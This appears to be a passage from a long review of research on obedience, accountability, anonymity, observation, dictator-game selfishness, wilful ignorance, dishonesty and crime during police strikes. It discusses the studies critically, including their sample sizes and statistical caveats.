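A full repetition of Milgram's experiment would now be very hard to get past an ethics committee. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger therefore stopped each session at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. He chose that point because, in the version he copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants had continued past it, and 26 of those 33 (79%) had continued to the highest shock. Of Burger's 40 participants in the basic condition, 28 (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with Milgram's 82.5%. With groups of 40, that difference could easily be due to chance.

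Burger had excluded people who seemed likely to find the experience too stressful, and he repeatedly reminded participants that they could leave and keep their money. Both could have affected the result. His method also cannot show what people would have done at 300 volts. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues used a similar limit in Poland, and 72 of 80 participants (90%) pressed every switch up to it. In France, Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012) replaced the scientist with the host of a fake television game show and kept the full range of shocks. About four in five contestants went to the end. High obedience to a confident authority is much better established than most findings about recalled power, although the size of the effect in Milgram's laboratory remains uncertain.

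### Surrendering responsibility or sharing a cause

Milgram's explanation was that people who enter a hierarchy can slip into what he called an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. They still care about carrying out their instructions well, but they feel that the person giving the instructions is responsible for the results. Some participants asked who would be responsible if the learner came to harm, and continued when the experimenter said that he would be. This account does not easily explain why the same person, under the same authority, obeys up to one switch and refuses at the next.

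*Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) offers an alternative explanation, which Haslam, Reicher and their colleagues call engaged followership. On this view, people obey because they identify with the authority and believe its cause is worthwhile. Milgram's participants thought they were helping science, and they were torn between loyalty to the experimenter and sympathy for the learner. Bringing the learner closer strengthened the sympathy, and sending the experimenter away weakened the loyalty. Jaffe made a similar appeal when he asked John Mark to be harsh for the sake of a good cause.

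The two accounts disagree about direct orders. If people surrender to authority, "You have no other choice" should be the most effective of the four replies. In Burger's study, everyone who heard it refused to go on. This is weaker evidence for engaged followership than it seems, because only people who had already resisted three times heard that reply. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) avoided this problem in *Nothing by Mere Authority* by randomly assigning people to hear different replies. Participants continued for longer when the reply appealed to the needs of the research than when it was a plain order. However, their task was to choose insulting words to describe groups of people on a screen, which is very different from shocking a man who has stopped answering.

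Other evidence from the Yale archive does not fit either account well. *Normalizing Trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) examines interviews held immediately after the sessions. Obedient participants most often said they had continued because they did not think the learner was really being harmed, and relatively few mentioned the importance of the research. These explanations may be excuses. If they are sincere, many participants continued because they trusted a scientist at Yale not to let anyone get hurt, not because they had given up their judgement or accepted a stranger's suffering for the sake of science.

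## Experiments on being accountable, anonymous or watched

In the Stanford prison experiment and Milgram's experiments, being answerable to someone seems to have made people behave worse. Other experiments have deliberately varied accountability, anonymity or observation, usually without giving participants any power. They help explain when the prospect of being seen or questioned restrains people.

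### When having to explain helps

In a typical experiment on accountability, some participants expect to explain their decisions to another person and others know that their answers are confidential. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that only a few special kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Before they form an opinion, people need to know that they will be questioned by someone whose views they don't know and who cares about how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

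Suppose a manager has to choose between two job candidates and explain her choice to a colleague from another department. If she doesn't know which candidate the colleague prefers, her safest course is to think of objections to each choice and check whether she can answer them. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarises several experiments in which this self-criticism improved people's judgment. In one, people who expected to justify their view of a legal case remembered the evidence better and no longer gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first.

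If the manager knows that her colleague favours the first candidate, she can simply agree. If she has already announced her choice, she may concentrate on defending it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these possibilities by asking people for their views on political issues. People who knew their audience's opinions shifted their own towards them. Those who didn't know thought about the issues in more complex ways, and those who had already committed to a position mostly looked for arguments for it.

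Professionals also adjust to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes between accountability changing what analysts think and changing only what they say they think, two effects that look alike from outside.

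The evidence for judging the process rather than the outcome is more mixed. Rus, in *The Dark Side of Leadership* (2009), cites research in which people accountable only for outcomes became more likely to persist with a failing course of action. But *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which people accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning did lead forecasters to share knowledge more effectively. The results probably conflict because forecasters repeatedly learn whether they were right and can change their methods, while a manager defending a single bad appointment mainly has a reputation to protect.

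Accountability can make people think harder without improving their answers. In one task, Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert from the hours he studied each week. Some participants also learned that Robert played tennis a few times a month and that his longest relationship had lasted two months. These irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among participants who had to justify their predictions. Accountable participants also made more use of relevant details, so they took more information into account but were no better at judging which of it mattered.

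Summing up the research, Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." But this conclusion is about how well people think, and most of these experiments gave participants no chance to enrich themselves. Someone who expects questions about an expense claim may take less money even if they don't think any more carefully.

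### Asking powerful people to explain themselves

Rus tested whether accountability makes powerful people less selfish. She told each of 82 business students that a test of cognitive style had qualified them to lead a team of four, although the other three members didn't exist. Leaders in the high-power group could use their evaluations to reprimand or fire subordinates, while those in the low-power group could only give feedback. Each leader then divided 420 points among the team, and every point they kept was an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes.

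Just before this decision, half of the leaders read that the experimenter would later interview them in detail about their reasons. The instructions stressed that the experimenter was interested in how they decided, not how many points they kept. This meets Lerner and Tetlock's main conditions, because leaders knew about the interview in advance, didn't know what the interviewer thought was fair, and expected questions about the process.

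An equal split would have given everyone 105 points. The table shows the average number that leaders kept.

| | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 149 | 121 |
| Low power | 125 | 124 |

Without the interview, leaders who could fire people kept about 24 points more than leaders who couldn't. Expecting an interview removed this difference and had almost no effect on leaders with little power. This supports Keltner and colleagues' prediction that accountability weakens the effect of power. The experiment is also one of the few to vary power and accountability separately, which Bendahan and colleagues didn't do.

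With about 20 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise. Among high-power leaders, the interview could plausibly have caused a reduction of anywhere from 12 to 44 points. It is also unclear which part of the interview mattered. Leaders who expected it had to prepare reasons, but they also knew they would soon sit opposite someone who knew how much they had taken. The experimenter had not threatened to punish anyone, so if the leaders believed the instructions, the worst they faced was embarrassment. The interview had an effect even though embarrassment is a much weaker sanction than an auditor can impose.

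Rus then surveyed 166 British managers. Among those who felt powerful, the ones who felt more accountable reported less self-serving behaviour, such as taking credit for their subordinates' work. Among those who felt less powerful, accountability made little difference. The managers were reporting their own misconduct, and those who felt closely watched at work may have been less willing to admit to it, even in an anonymous survey. Managers who felt more powerful also tended to feel more accountable, with a correlation of 0.44, so people in ordinary organisations can feel powerful without feeling unaccountable.

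*Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports the same pattern across three studies. It comes from the same line of research, so it is not an independent replication.

### Stealing sweets at Halloween

The best-known experiment on anonymity is reported in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (1976). Edward Diener and colleagues observed more than 1,300 children in costume at 27 homes in Seattle. A woman answered the door, told the children to take one sweet each, and left them alone with the sweets and a bowl of coins. A hidden observer recorded who took extra sweets or any money.

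The woman asked some of the children for their names and where they lived, and left the others anonymous. Some children arrived alone and others in groups. These are the percentages who stole:

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gave name and address | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| Anonymous | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Anonymity by itself raised the rate of stealing by about 14 percentage points, and being in a group raised it by about 13. If the two effects had added up, about 35% of anonymous children in groups would have stolen, but 57% did.

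The researchers could choose which children to ask for their names, but not which children came with friends, so the effect of groups is less certain than the effect of anonymity. Children in groups may have been older or bolder, and they could copy the first child who took a handful. Asking for a name and address removed a child's anonymity, but it also made punishment more likely, because the child could then expect a telephone call to a parent. Fear of punishment could explain why children on their own stole nearly three times as often when nobody had asked who they were.

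### Losing restraint or following the group

Diener's team designed the experiment to test deindividuation, the idea that people in groups stop paying attention to themselves as individuals and so lose their usual self-restraint. Leon Festinger and two colleagues introduced the term in 1952, and Zimbardo later developed the theory. He predicted that anonymity, crowds and shared responsibility would lead to impulsive and often destructive behaviour. He applied this idea when he gave the Stanford guards mirrored sunglasses.

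Tom Postmes and Russell Spears tested the theory in *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (1998), a meta-analysis of 60 studies. They found that anonymity and large groups did little on average to make people break general social norms. They also found little evidence for the theory's proposed mechanism, that people become less aware of themselves and therefore less inhibited. People in these conditions tended instead to follow the norms of the particular situation.

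Postmes and Spears concluded that the evidence favoured a rival theory, which Spears had helped to develop with Stephen Reicher, later one of the organisers of the BBC prison study. In this theory, a person in an anonymous group keeps their identity but thinks of themselves more as a member of the group. When individual differences are harder to see, the group's standards have more influence. The theory therefore predicts that anonymous fans of a football club will behave aggressively if aggression is normal among those fans, and peacefully if it isn't.

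A meta-analysis like this compares experiments that differ in many ways besides their norms, and the researchers who did it had a stake in the answer. Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing had run a more direct test in 1979. They dressed women either in robes resembling those of the Ku Klux Klan or in nurses' uniforms, and asked them to set the level of electric shocks for another person. Some of the women were identifiable and others were anonymous. Anonymous women in nurses' uniforms chose significantly milder shocks than identifiable women in the same uniforms. Anonymity led the women in robes to choose slightly stronger shocks, but that difference could have been due to chance. The costumes may have hinted at what the experimenters expected, as the guards' uniforms did at Stanford. But such a hint would not explain why anonymity led the "nurses" to choose milder shocks, unless people also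 follow hints more closely when they are anonymous.

The rival theory only partly explains the Halloween results. It can explain why so many children stole in anonymous groups, since grabbing extra sweets may be normal among friends out on Halloween. It is less able to explain the behaviour of children who came alone, because they had no group with them to follow. Anonymity probably has at least two effects. It makes people expect fewer consequences for wrongdoing, and it can strengthen a group's influence on its members. If the group approves of cruelty, both effects make cruelty more likely. In a group of volunteers or nurses, the group's influence can outweigh the first effect, so removing people's names could reduce harm.

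### Pictures of eyes

If people behave better when others can identify them, a mere reminder of being watched might have a similar effect. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested this in a university coffee room in Newcastle, where staff paid for their drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks, the researchers alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above the price list. *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting* (2006) reported that people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

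The photographs didn't change the chance of punishment. The researchers suggested that people respond automatically to eyes because a good reputation matters so much in human life. But the experiment took place in a single room and compared only five weeks with each kind of photograph, so a few conscientious or forgetful coffee drinkers could have affected the totals considerably.

Later meta-analyses have had mixed results. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity*, combined the experiments on giving and found that pictures of eyes affected neither how much people gave nor how likely they were to give anything. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019), in *Do "Watching Eyes" Influence Antisocial Behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants on behaviour such as littering and theft, and estimated that pictures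 of eyes reduced the risk of it by 35%.

Both results could be correct, because someone who fears disapproval has a clear reason not to litter but less reason to give a stranger more than usual. However, the second estimate comes from a fairly small set of experiments, and publication bias could have inflated it.

Some of these experiments also tested more than a picture of eyes. Nettle and colleagues put up signs at bicycle racks on a university campus with a large pair of eyes and the words "Cycle thieves, we are watching you". Over the following year, thefts fell by 62% at those racks but rose by 65% elsewhere on campus. Thieves could have read the signs as a warning about cameras or patrols, so the drop at those racks may be due to ordinary deterrence. The rise elsewhere suggests that the signs moved many of the thefts rather than preventing them.

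### Doing worse after doing well

Being watched can also give people some room to behave worse. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as when someone volunteers all morning and then drops litter on the way home. One explanation is that the good deed reassures people about their own character, so a small lapse harms their self-image less. Another is that the deed reassures other people about the character of the person who did it.

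The basic moral licensing effect has been in doubt for some time. None of the three experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which had 105, 150 and 940 participants, reproduced the original finding that people become less generous after writing about their good qualities. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* applied two corrections to the published results. One reduced the average effect to −0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) found reliable licensing only in studies that measured whether people later did something bad, rather than whether they failed to do something good.

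Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), offer an explanation for these mixed results. They combined 115 experiments, with a total of 21,770 participants, and classified them by whether anyone could see what participants did. The licensing effect was 0.65 standard deviations when participants answered directly to an experimenter or knew that someone would see their responses, and 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for publication bias reduced these effects to 0.51 and about zero. The corrected effect was also about zero when other people were present but not directly observing.

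The results fit an explanation of licensing based on reputation better than one based on self-image. If licensing depended on self-image, it should also occur in private, because people know what good deeds they have done. If it depends on reputation, people who have just impressed an observer can risk a small lapse, while others still need to make a good impression. This would also help to explain the failed replications, many of which took place online, where participants usually see nobody.

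The evidence for licensing under observation is still thin. It comes from only 11 results and 546 participants, and the corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. Observation was not randomly assigned across experiments, so the observed studies may have differed from the unobserved ones in other ways. Rotella and colleagues accept that their comparison is correlational and regard the role of self-image as unsettled.

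Each experiment compared people who had just done something good with people who had not, usually under the same degree of observation. The finding therefore does not mean that people behave worse when someone is watching. Observation could improve everyone's conduct, but improve it less among those who had already made a good impression. An official with a reputation for honesty might respond less to scrutiny than a newcomer would, but only if the effect found among strangers in a laboratory also holds among people who have known each other for years.

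## Selfishness and excuses in money-sharing games

Rotella and colleagues had to compare experiments that differed in many ways besides whether anyone was watching. Money-sharing games allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can keep the decision the same and change who will find out about it. They can also change how easily people can find an excuse to keep the money.

The simplest money-sharing game is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, typically divides a sum such as $10 with another, and neither learns who the other is. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 131 papers and found that dictators gave about 28% of the money on average, whereas people who cared only about their own money would give nothing. Economists have often taken such results as evidence that people care about fairness for its own sake.

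However, in most of these experiments the experimenter knows what each dictator did. Dictators may give partly to look good to the experimenter, or to do what the experiment seems to call for.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991; journal version 1994) presents a game designed so that only the dictator could know what the dictator had done. Fourteen students acted as dictators in one room, and each took an envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept any ten items and sealed the rest in the envelope, so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. Another student then took them to the recipients in a second room. A recipient who found only blank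 paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had been selfish or had never had any money to give.

About two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money left none of it. Only two left half, and one left $9. About 20% of dictators gave $4 or more in earlier experiments with the usual procedure. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they care what others think of them.

But the cardboard boxes and blank slips also drew attention to the secrecy, and students may have inferred that the researchers expected them to keep the money. Another version of the game reduced giving nearly as much without hiding anything from the experimenter. Dictators in that version earned their role by doing well in a quiz, the instructions described the division as a sale, and nobody gave half. The difference between this version and the secret one was small enough to be due to chance, so feeling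 entitled to the money may matter about as much as secrecy.

Later experiments gave mixed results on how much secrecy matters. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator Game Giving: Rules of Fairness versus Acts of Kindness*, found no evidence that giving depended on whether the experimenter knew what each person gave, and suggested that differences in the written instructions explained the earlier results. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that in a later anonymous game run by Hoffman and two of her colleagues, people still shared the money about 40% of the time. When Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money first and choose in secret, about 95% kept all of it.

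### Adding the option to take

Suppose a dictator gives away $1 because she would rather the recipient had it. She should still give $1 if the researcher adds an option she doesn't want, such as taking $1 from the recipient. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested this with nearly 200 dictators at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5, and dictators received another $5 that they could share. Some dictators could also take money from the recipient. In the last version, both participants first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

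| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The minus signs mean that dictators took money on average. Adding one option that most dictators could have ignored halved the share who gave anything. List suggests that people judge what counts as decent behaviour by the options available. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it looks quite restrained when the dictator could have taken $5.

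Bardsley's *Dictator game giving* (2008) reports a similar result and suggests that generosity in these games may be an artefact of the experiment. Engel's meta-analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined his data and found that it reduced giving.

These results also offer another explanation for why the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study became more selfish when they gained a very selfish option. The longer list of options may have changed what they saw as the norm.

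Most dictators in List's experiment took less than they could, especially when the recipient had worked for the money. In that version, 66% neither gave nor took anything, and 28% took something. People who won't give a stranger money may still be unwilling to take the stranger's earnings, even though nobody will punish them for it.

### Sharing outside an experiment

In all these games, people know they are in an experiment and that the researcher wants to see whether they share. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a version that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran in Las Vegas without telling the participants. One actor talked on the phone near a bus stop. A second actor, pretending to be late for a ride to the airport, offered $20 in casino chips to people waiting alone. Sometimes the second actor added that they could split the chips with the man on the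 phone however they liked.

None of the 60 people who received chips in this way gave him any, so it is unlikely that more than about 5% of such people would share. The post concludes from this that people give in dictator games only because they know they are in an experiment.

That conclusion is too strong for one study. Laboratory instructions present the recipient as a partner and make sharing the subject of the decision. The man on the phone had no such claim to the chips, even when the other actor mentioned him. The experiment shows that people who would share in a laboratory may not share a windfall with a stranger on the street. It doesn't show what people do when nobody is watching, because the bus stop was a public place. Other kindnesses are more common outside the laboratory. For example, some households in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment forwarded misdelivered letters.

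### Choosing not to know

Dictators can also keep money more comfortably if they avoid finding out whom it hurts. An executive who orders a supplier to cut costs, for example, may prefer not to ask how. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reproduced this kind of situation with two options. Option A always pays the chooser $6 and option B always pays $5. What the other person gets depends on which of two equally likely cases applies:

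| | Conflicting case | Aligned case |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Chooser $6, other person $1 | Chooser $6, other person $5 |
| Option B | Chooser $5, other person $5 | Chooser $5, other person $1 |

In the conflicting case, the chooser had to give up $1 for the other person to gain $4. In the aligned case, A was better for both. Choosers knew the payoffs in both cases but not which case applied. They could find out for free by clicking a button.

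A separate group knew from the start that they were in the conflicting case, and 74% of them chose B. When the case was hidden, 44% of choosers never clicked the button. Among choosers who were in the conflicting case but weren't told so at the start, only 37% chose B, and everyone who never clicked chose A.

Ignorance works as an excuse because A is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which case applies. Both options give the other person an average of $3, so choosing B would cost the chooser $1 without helping the other person on average. The decision not to look is hard to justify. A chooser who looks can pick B in the conflicting case and A in the aligned case, so the other person always gets $5. Compared with choosing A blindly, this costs the chooser an average of 50 cents and gives the other person an average of $2 more.

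Looking therefore offers the same trade as choosing B in the conflicting case, since the other person gains $4 for every dollar the chooser gives up. If 74% of people accept this trade when they know the facts, about 74% should look. Only 56% did, which suggests that some people are generous when they know a selfish choice would hurt someone, but would rather not find out whether it would.

*Objective and subjective compliance* (Spiekermann and Weiss, 2013) explains this by distinguishing two ways of following a moral norm. Some people think that what they should do depends on the facts, so they want as much information as possible. Others think it depends on what they believe, so that ignorance can free them from an obligation, and they look only for information that is likely to reduce what they have to do. The people judging them sometimes accept this excuse too. *Willful Ignorance in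 Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) cites an experiment in which ignorance helped protect choosers from blame.

Dana and colleagues tested two other excuses. In one version, two choosers decided at the same time, and either could ensure an equal share for everyone. In another, a computer made the choice if the chooser took too long. Choosers were more selfish in both versions. Some let the computer choose even though they seemed to have enough time to decide.

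### Does secrecy explain the result?

Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with choices hidden from the experimenter. Their paper, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, is a comment on the original and has the same main title. They also worried that people might have had innocent reasons for not clicking the button. Clicking takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than harm caused by action. So they made each chooser open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other person's payoffs.

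About 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the conflicting case, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% of people who knew the payoffs from the start. But only about 27 people made choices in the experiment, and the percentages imply about nine people in each of these groups, so the estimates are very imprecise. The reported *p*-value of 0.028 also seems to come from a test that counted only differences in the expected direction. A test for differences in either direction would give about 0.057, just above the usual cut-off.

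Even so, 78% is high given that nobody could know what these people had done. Far fewer people were generous in Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game, which was also secret. One likely reason is that the recipient in the envelope game got only $1 for each dollar the dictator gave up, instead of $4. Secrecy may have less effect when a small sacrifice does someone else a lot of good.

### Excuse or inattention?

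Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments on wilful ignorance covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than in experiments where everyone was informed. Two of the researchers report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that this was a difference between about 55% when people knew the consequences of their choice and 39% when they could avoid knowing.

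The main rival explanation is that some participants clicked through the experiment without thinking about the button. Vu and her co-author argue that inattention can't be the full explanation. Participants who looked at the information were 7 percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than those who received it automatically, which suggests that generous people were more likely to look. If looking had been purely accidental, those who looked would have been no more generous than the others.

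This is a fairly small difference, and we can use it to estimate what the people who stayed ignorant would have done if informed. Suppose 55% of all participants would be altruistic with full information, and 62% of those who looked were. The people who looked made up 60% of participants, so the remaining 40% must include enough altruistic people to bring the average back to 55%:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.60 \times 0.62}{0.40} \approx 0.45$$

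So roughly 45% of the people who stayed ignorant would have made the altruistic choice if someone had told them the facts. These people might have been looking for an excuse, or they might not have been paying attention; the calculation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Inattention could still be the main cause despite the gap between 45% and 62%, because careful people might also tend to be more generous.

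Exley and Kessler (2023) addressed this problem more directly with a control condition in which avoiding information could not protect anyone's image. Grossman and Hua report that Exley and Kessler found concern about image explained some of the ignorance, but inattention also played a large role. Momsen and Ohndorf (2023) argue that inattention alone can't explain the ignorance. Some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, which laziness doesn't easily explain. The 40% figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the share of people who deliberately avoided the facts.

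### How much the set-up matters

Grossman and Hua collected the rates of ignorance from 14 published studies that used the same basic game as Dana and colleagues. The rates varied widely, from 16% to 73%, but the overall rate was 45%, almost exactly the original result.

People avoid information less when fairness costs them less, and more when they are short of time, which makes sense if ignorance serves as an excuse. Small changes in presentation can also have large effects. In one experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when the payoffs appeared unless they chose to hide them.

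This default effect fits both explanations. Inattentive people tend to accept the default, while people who want an excuse may find it easier to leave a button alone than to choose ignorance openly. Grossman and Hua favour the second explanation, because people readily override the default when ignorance no longer excuses selfishness. However, Larson and Capra found a high rate of ignorance even when people had to choose it actively.

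The layout of the screen has produced inconsistent results too. In a 2025 experiment, far fewer people chose to stay ignorant when they decided whether to look and how to divide the money on separate screens rather than on the same one. In Grossman's earlier work, the two layouts had given nearly identical rates. Researchers have also found in pilot studies that minor changes in wording can have outsized effects. This is a reason for caution when rerunning such games with people or language models.

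In some settings, people don't seem to use the excuse at all. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, from donations to charity and from games involving trust. They can't fully explain these exceptions. It may be harder to ignore the interests of someone who has just trusted you, but that wouldn't explain the Norwegian results. Some people avoid information for generous reasons, refusing to learn how much they could gain so that it won't tempt them. This is rare and often disappears when the set-up changes slightly.

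### Lying about a die roll

Keeping money in a dictator game breaks no explicit rule. Experiments on lying test whether people break a clear rule when nobody can catch them. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number. Participants earned one Swiss franc for reporting a one, two for a two and so on up to five, but nothing for a six. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular person had lied, but they could compare the whole group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

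The average payment would be 2.5 francs if everyone were honest, and 5 francs if everyone cared only about money and so reported a five. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 broadly similar studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the Swiss version, this would mean an average payment of about 3.1 francs.

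Some people who lied also seem to have claimed less than they could have. In the original experiment, 35% reported a five and 27% reported a four, when honest reports would have produced about 17% of each. A false five was just as safe as a false four and paid more, but a four may have felt like a smaller lie or looked less suspicious. Abeler and colleagues tested many possible explanations against the data and concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

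Deterrence alone can't easily explain this restraint. Nobody can be punished for lying, so a person with no other reason to be honest should always report a five. Self-image probably accounts for part of the honesty, but the experiment can't show how much, because the experimenter still sees the reported number. Someone who reports a five may worry that the experimenter will suspect a lie, even though nobody can prove it.

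Comparing the die-roll experiments with Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game, in which most dictators kept everything, suggests that secrecy weakens some restraints more than others. People can keep a windfall without thinking of themselves as cheats, but that is harder after lying about a die roll. List's dictators made a similar distinction when they refused to give strangers money but did not take money the strangers had earned.

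## Field evidence from lapses in enforcement and oversight

More is at stake when a city loses its police or a mayor enters a final term than when someone in a laboratory lies about a die roll to gain a few francs from the experimenters. Researchers can rarely arrange such lapses in enforcement or oversight, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments that compare places where enforcement changed with places where it stayed the same.

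### Cities without police

On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police, whom they saw as a potential military threat, according to the National Museum of Denmark. Copenhagen then had no regular police until the German surrender in May 1945. In *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), Trolle (1945) describes this period from the prosecutor's office he ran. The Germans held 100 detectives at police headquarters and hoped to make them work, but the detectives would only take reports by telephone and write up a few cases. An improvised watch corps caught some offenders, and the courts and prisons kept operating.

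Events in Copenhagen therefore came close to a separate test of how the likelihood of punishment affects crime. Offenders who reached court were still punished, and sentences became harsher, but far fewer offenders were likely to reach court. In the figures criminologists usually cite, robberies rose from about ten a year in 1939 to ten a month in 1943, and then to more than a hundred a month after the police disappeared. Thefts reported to insurers rose at least tenfold, while fraud and embezzlement hardly changed.

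Robberies began rising while the police were still working, so wartime conditions alone could multiply crime. The contrast between types of crime is better evidence of the effect of losing the police. A victim of embezzlement usually knows who did it, so the embezzler gains less from the absence of detectives. If people had simply become less honest, embezzlement should have risen too, although it can take a long time to come to light.

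Trolle warns that the politics of the occupation shaped many of these events. By December, criminals were claiming to belong to the resistance. In the spring, killings increased but robberies fell, although the police had not returned. He also mentions that few people reported sexual offences, but this may only be because victims had nobody to report them to.

Montreal's police and firefighters walked out over pay for about 16 hours on 7 October 1969. *The Blank Slate* (2002), by Steven Pinker, who grew up in the city, lists six bank robberies, about a hundred looted shops and twelve fires. Two people died, one of them a provincial police officer shot during an attack on a limousine company's garage. Taxi drivers who had long resented the company's hold on the airport trade led the attack, and the strike gave them an opportunity to act on that grievance. The fires are also hard to attribute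 to the absence of police, since the firefighters were on strike too.

The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Argentinian police force strike for better pay, 2013* describes a similar but larger case. Police in several provinces stopped work in December 2013, when analysts put inflation at about 25%. Looting and robberies followed, with hundreds of injuries and more than a dozen deaths. As in Montreal, we have no comparison with similar places that kept their police, so we can't tell how much of the disorder would have happened anyway.

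### Police strikes in Brazil

Brazil has had enough police strikes for researchers to make such comparisons. Its Military Police are the ordinary uniformed officers who patrol the streets. The constitution forbids them to strike, but they have done so dozens of times, usually over pay.

Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, studied a police strike in the state of Ceará that began on 19 February 2020 and lasted 12 days. Police associations said that about 65% of officers took part. The government sent up to 2,500 soldiers, so Aziani estimates that policing fell by about half. Using weekly homicide counts since 2015, he forecast that there would have been 68 and 65 killings in the two weeks without a strike. The actual numbers were 201 and 137. In the week after the strike there were 72 killings, the same as in the week before it.

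Aziani also compared Ceará with Alagoas, another violent state in the same region, whose police kept working. Homicides rose in Alagoas too, from an average of about 23 a week to 37. Carnival fell in the first week of the strike and may explain some of this, in which case it also explains some of the rise in Ceará. After allowing for the change in Alagoas, Aziani reports that the strike increased homicides by between 76% and 105%. These percentages are too low, because he read them straight off a model of the logarithm of homicides. The correct conversion is

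$$e^{0.761} - 1 \approx 1.14 \qquad e^{1.045} - 1 \approx 1.84$$

so the model implies increases of 114% to 184%, which is closer to the forecasts. With only one comparison state and two weeks of strike, the exact figure remains uncertain, but homicides clearly more than doubled.

*Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022), a set of slides that has not been peer reviewed, covers more kinds of crime. Guerra studied a six-day strike in Ceará around New Year 2012, which took about 70% of officers off the streets, and a twelve-day strike in Bahia a few weeks later, which removed about 30%. He compared police districts in these states with 50 districts in Pernambuco and Alagoas. The table shows the estimated change in each crime relative to its usual daily number.

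| Crime | Ceará | Bahia |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | +147% | +77% |
| Robbery | +214% | +42% |
| Vehicle robbery | +533% | +94% |
| Theft | +23% (could be chance) | −16% |
| Vehicle theft | +31% (could be chance) | −8% (could be chance) |
| Sexual assault | −33% (could be chance) | +4% (could be chance) |

Robbery, which means taking something by force or threat, rose much more than theft. People may not have bothered to report a stolen bicycle during a strike, but owners usually report a missing car however they lost it, so the gap between vehicle robbery and vehicle theft is probably real. A likely reason is that a patrol can interrupt a robbery, whereas someone who takes a parked car at night is unlikely to meet the police even when they are on duty.

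The working paper *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) compares states affected by 29 Military Police strikes between 2000 and 2019 with other states, day by day. Homicides were 45% higher during strikes, with a plausible range from 14% to 77%. Almost all the extra deaths were shootings, and almost all the victims were men. There was no clear rise in killings at home or in traffic deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes but do little patrolling, had no clear effect on homicides.

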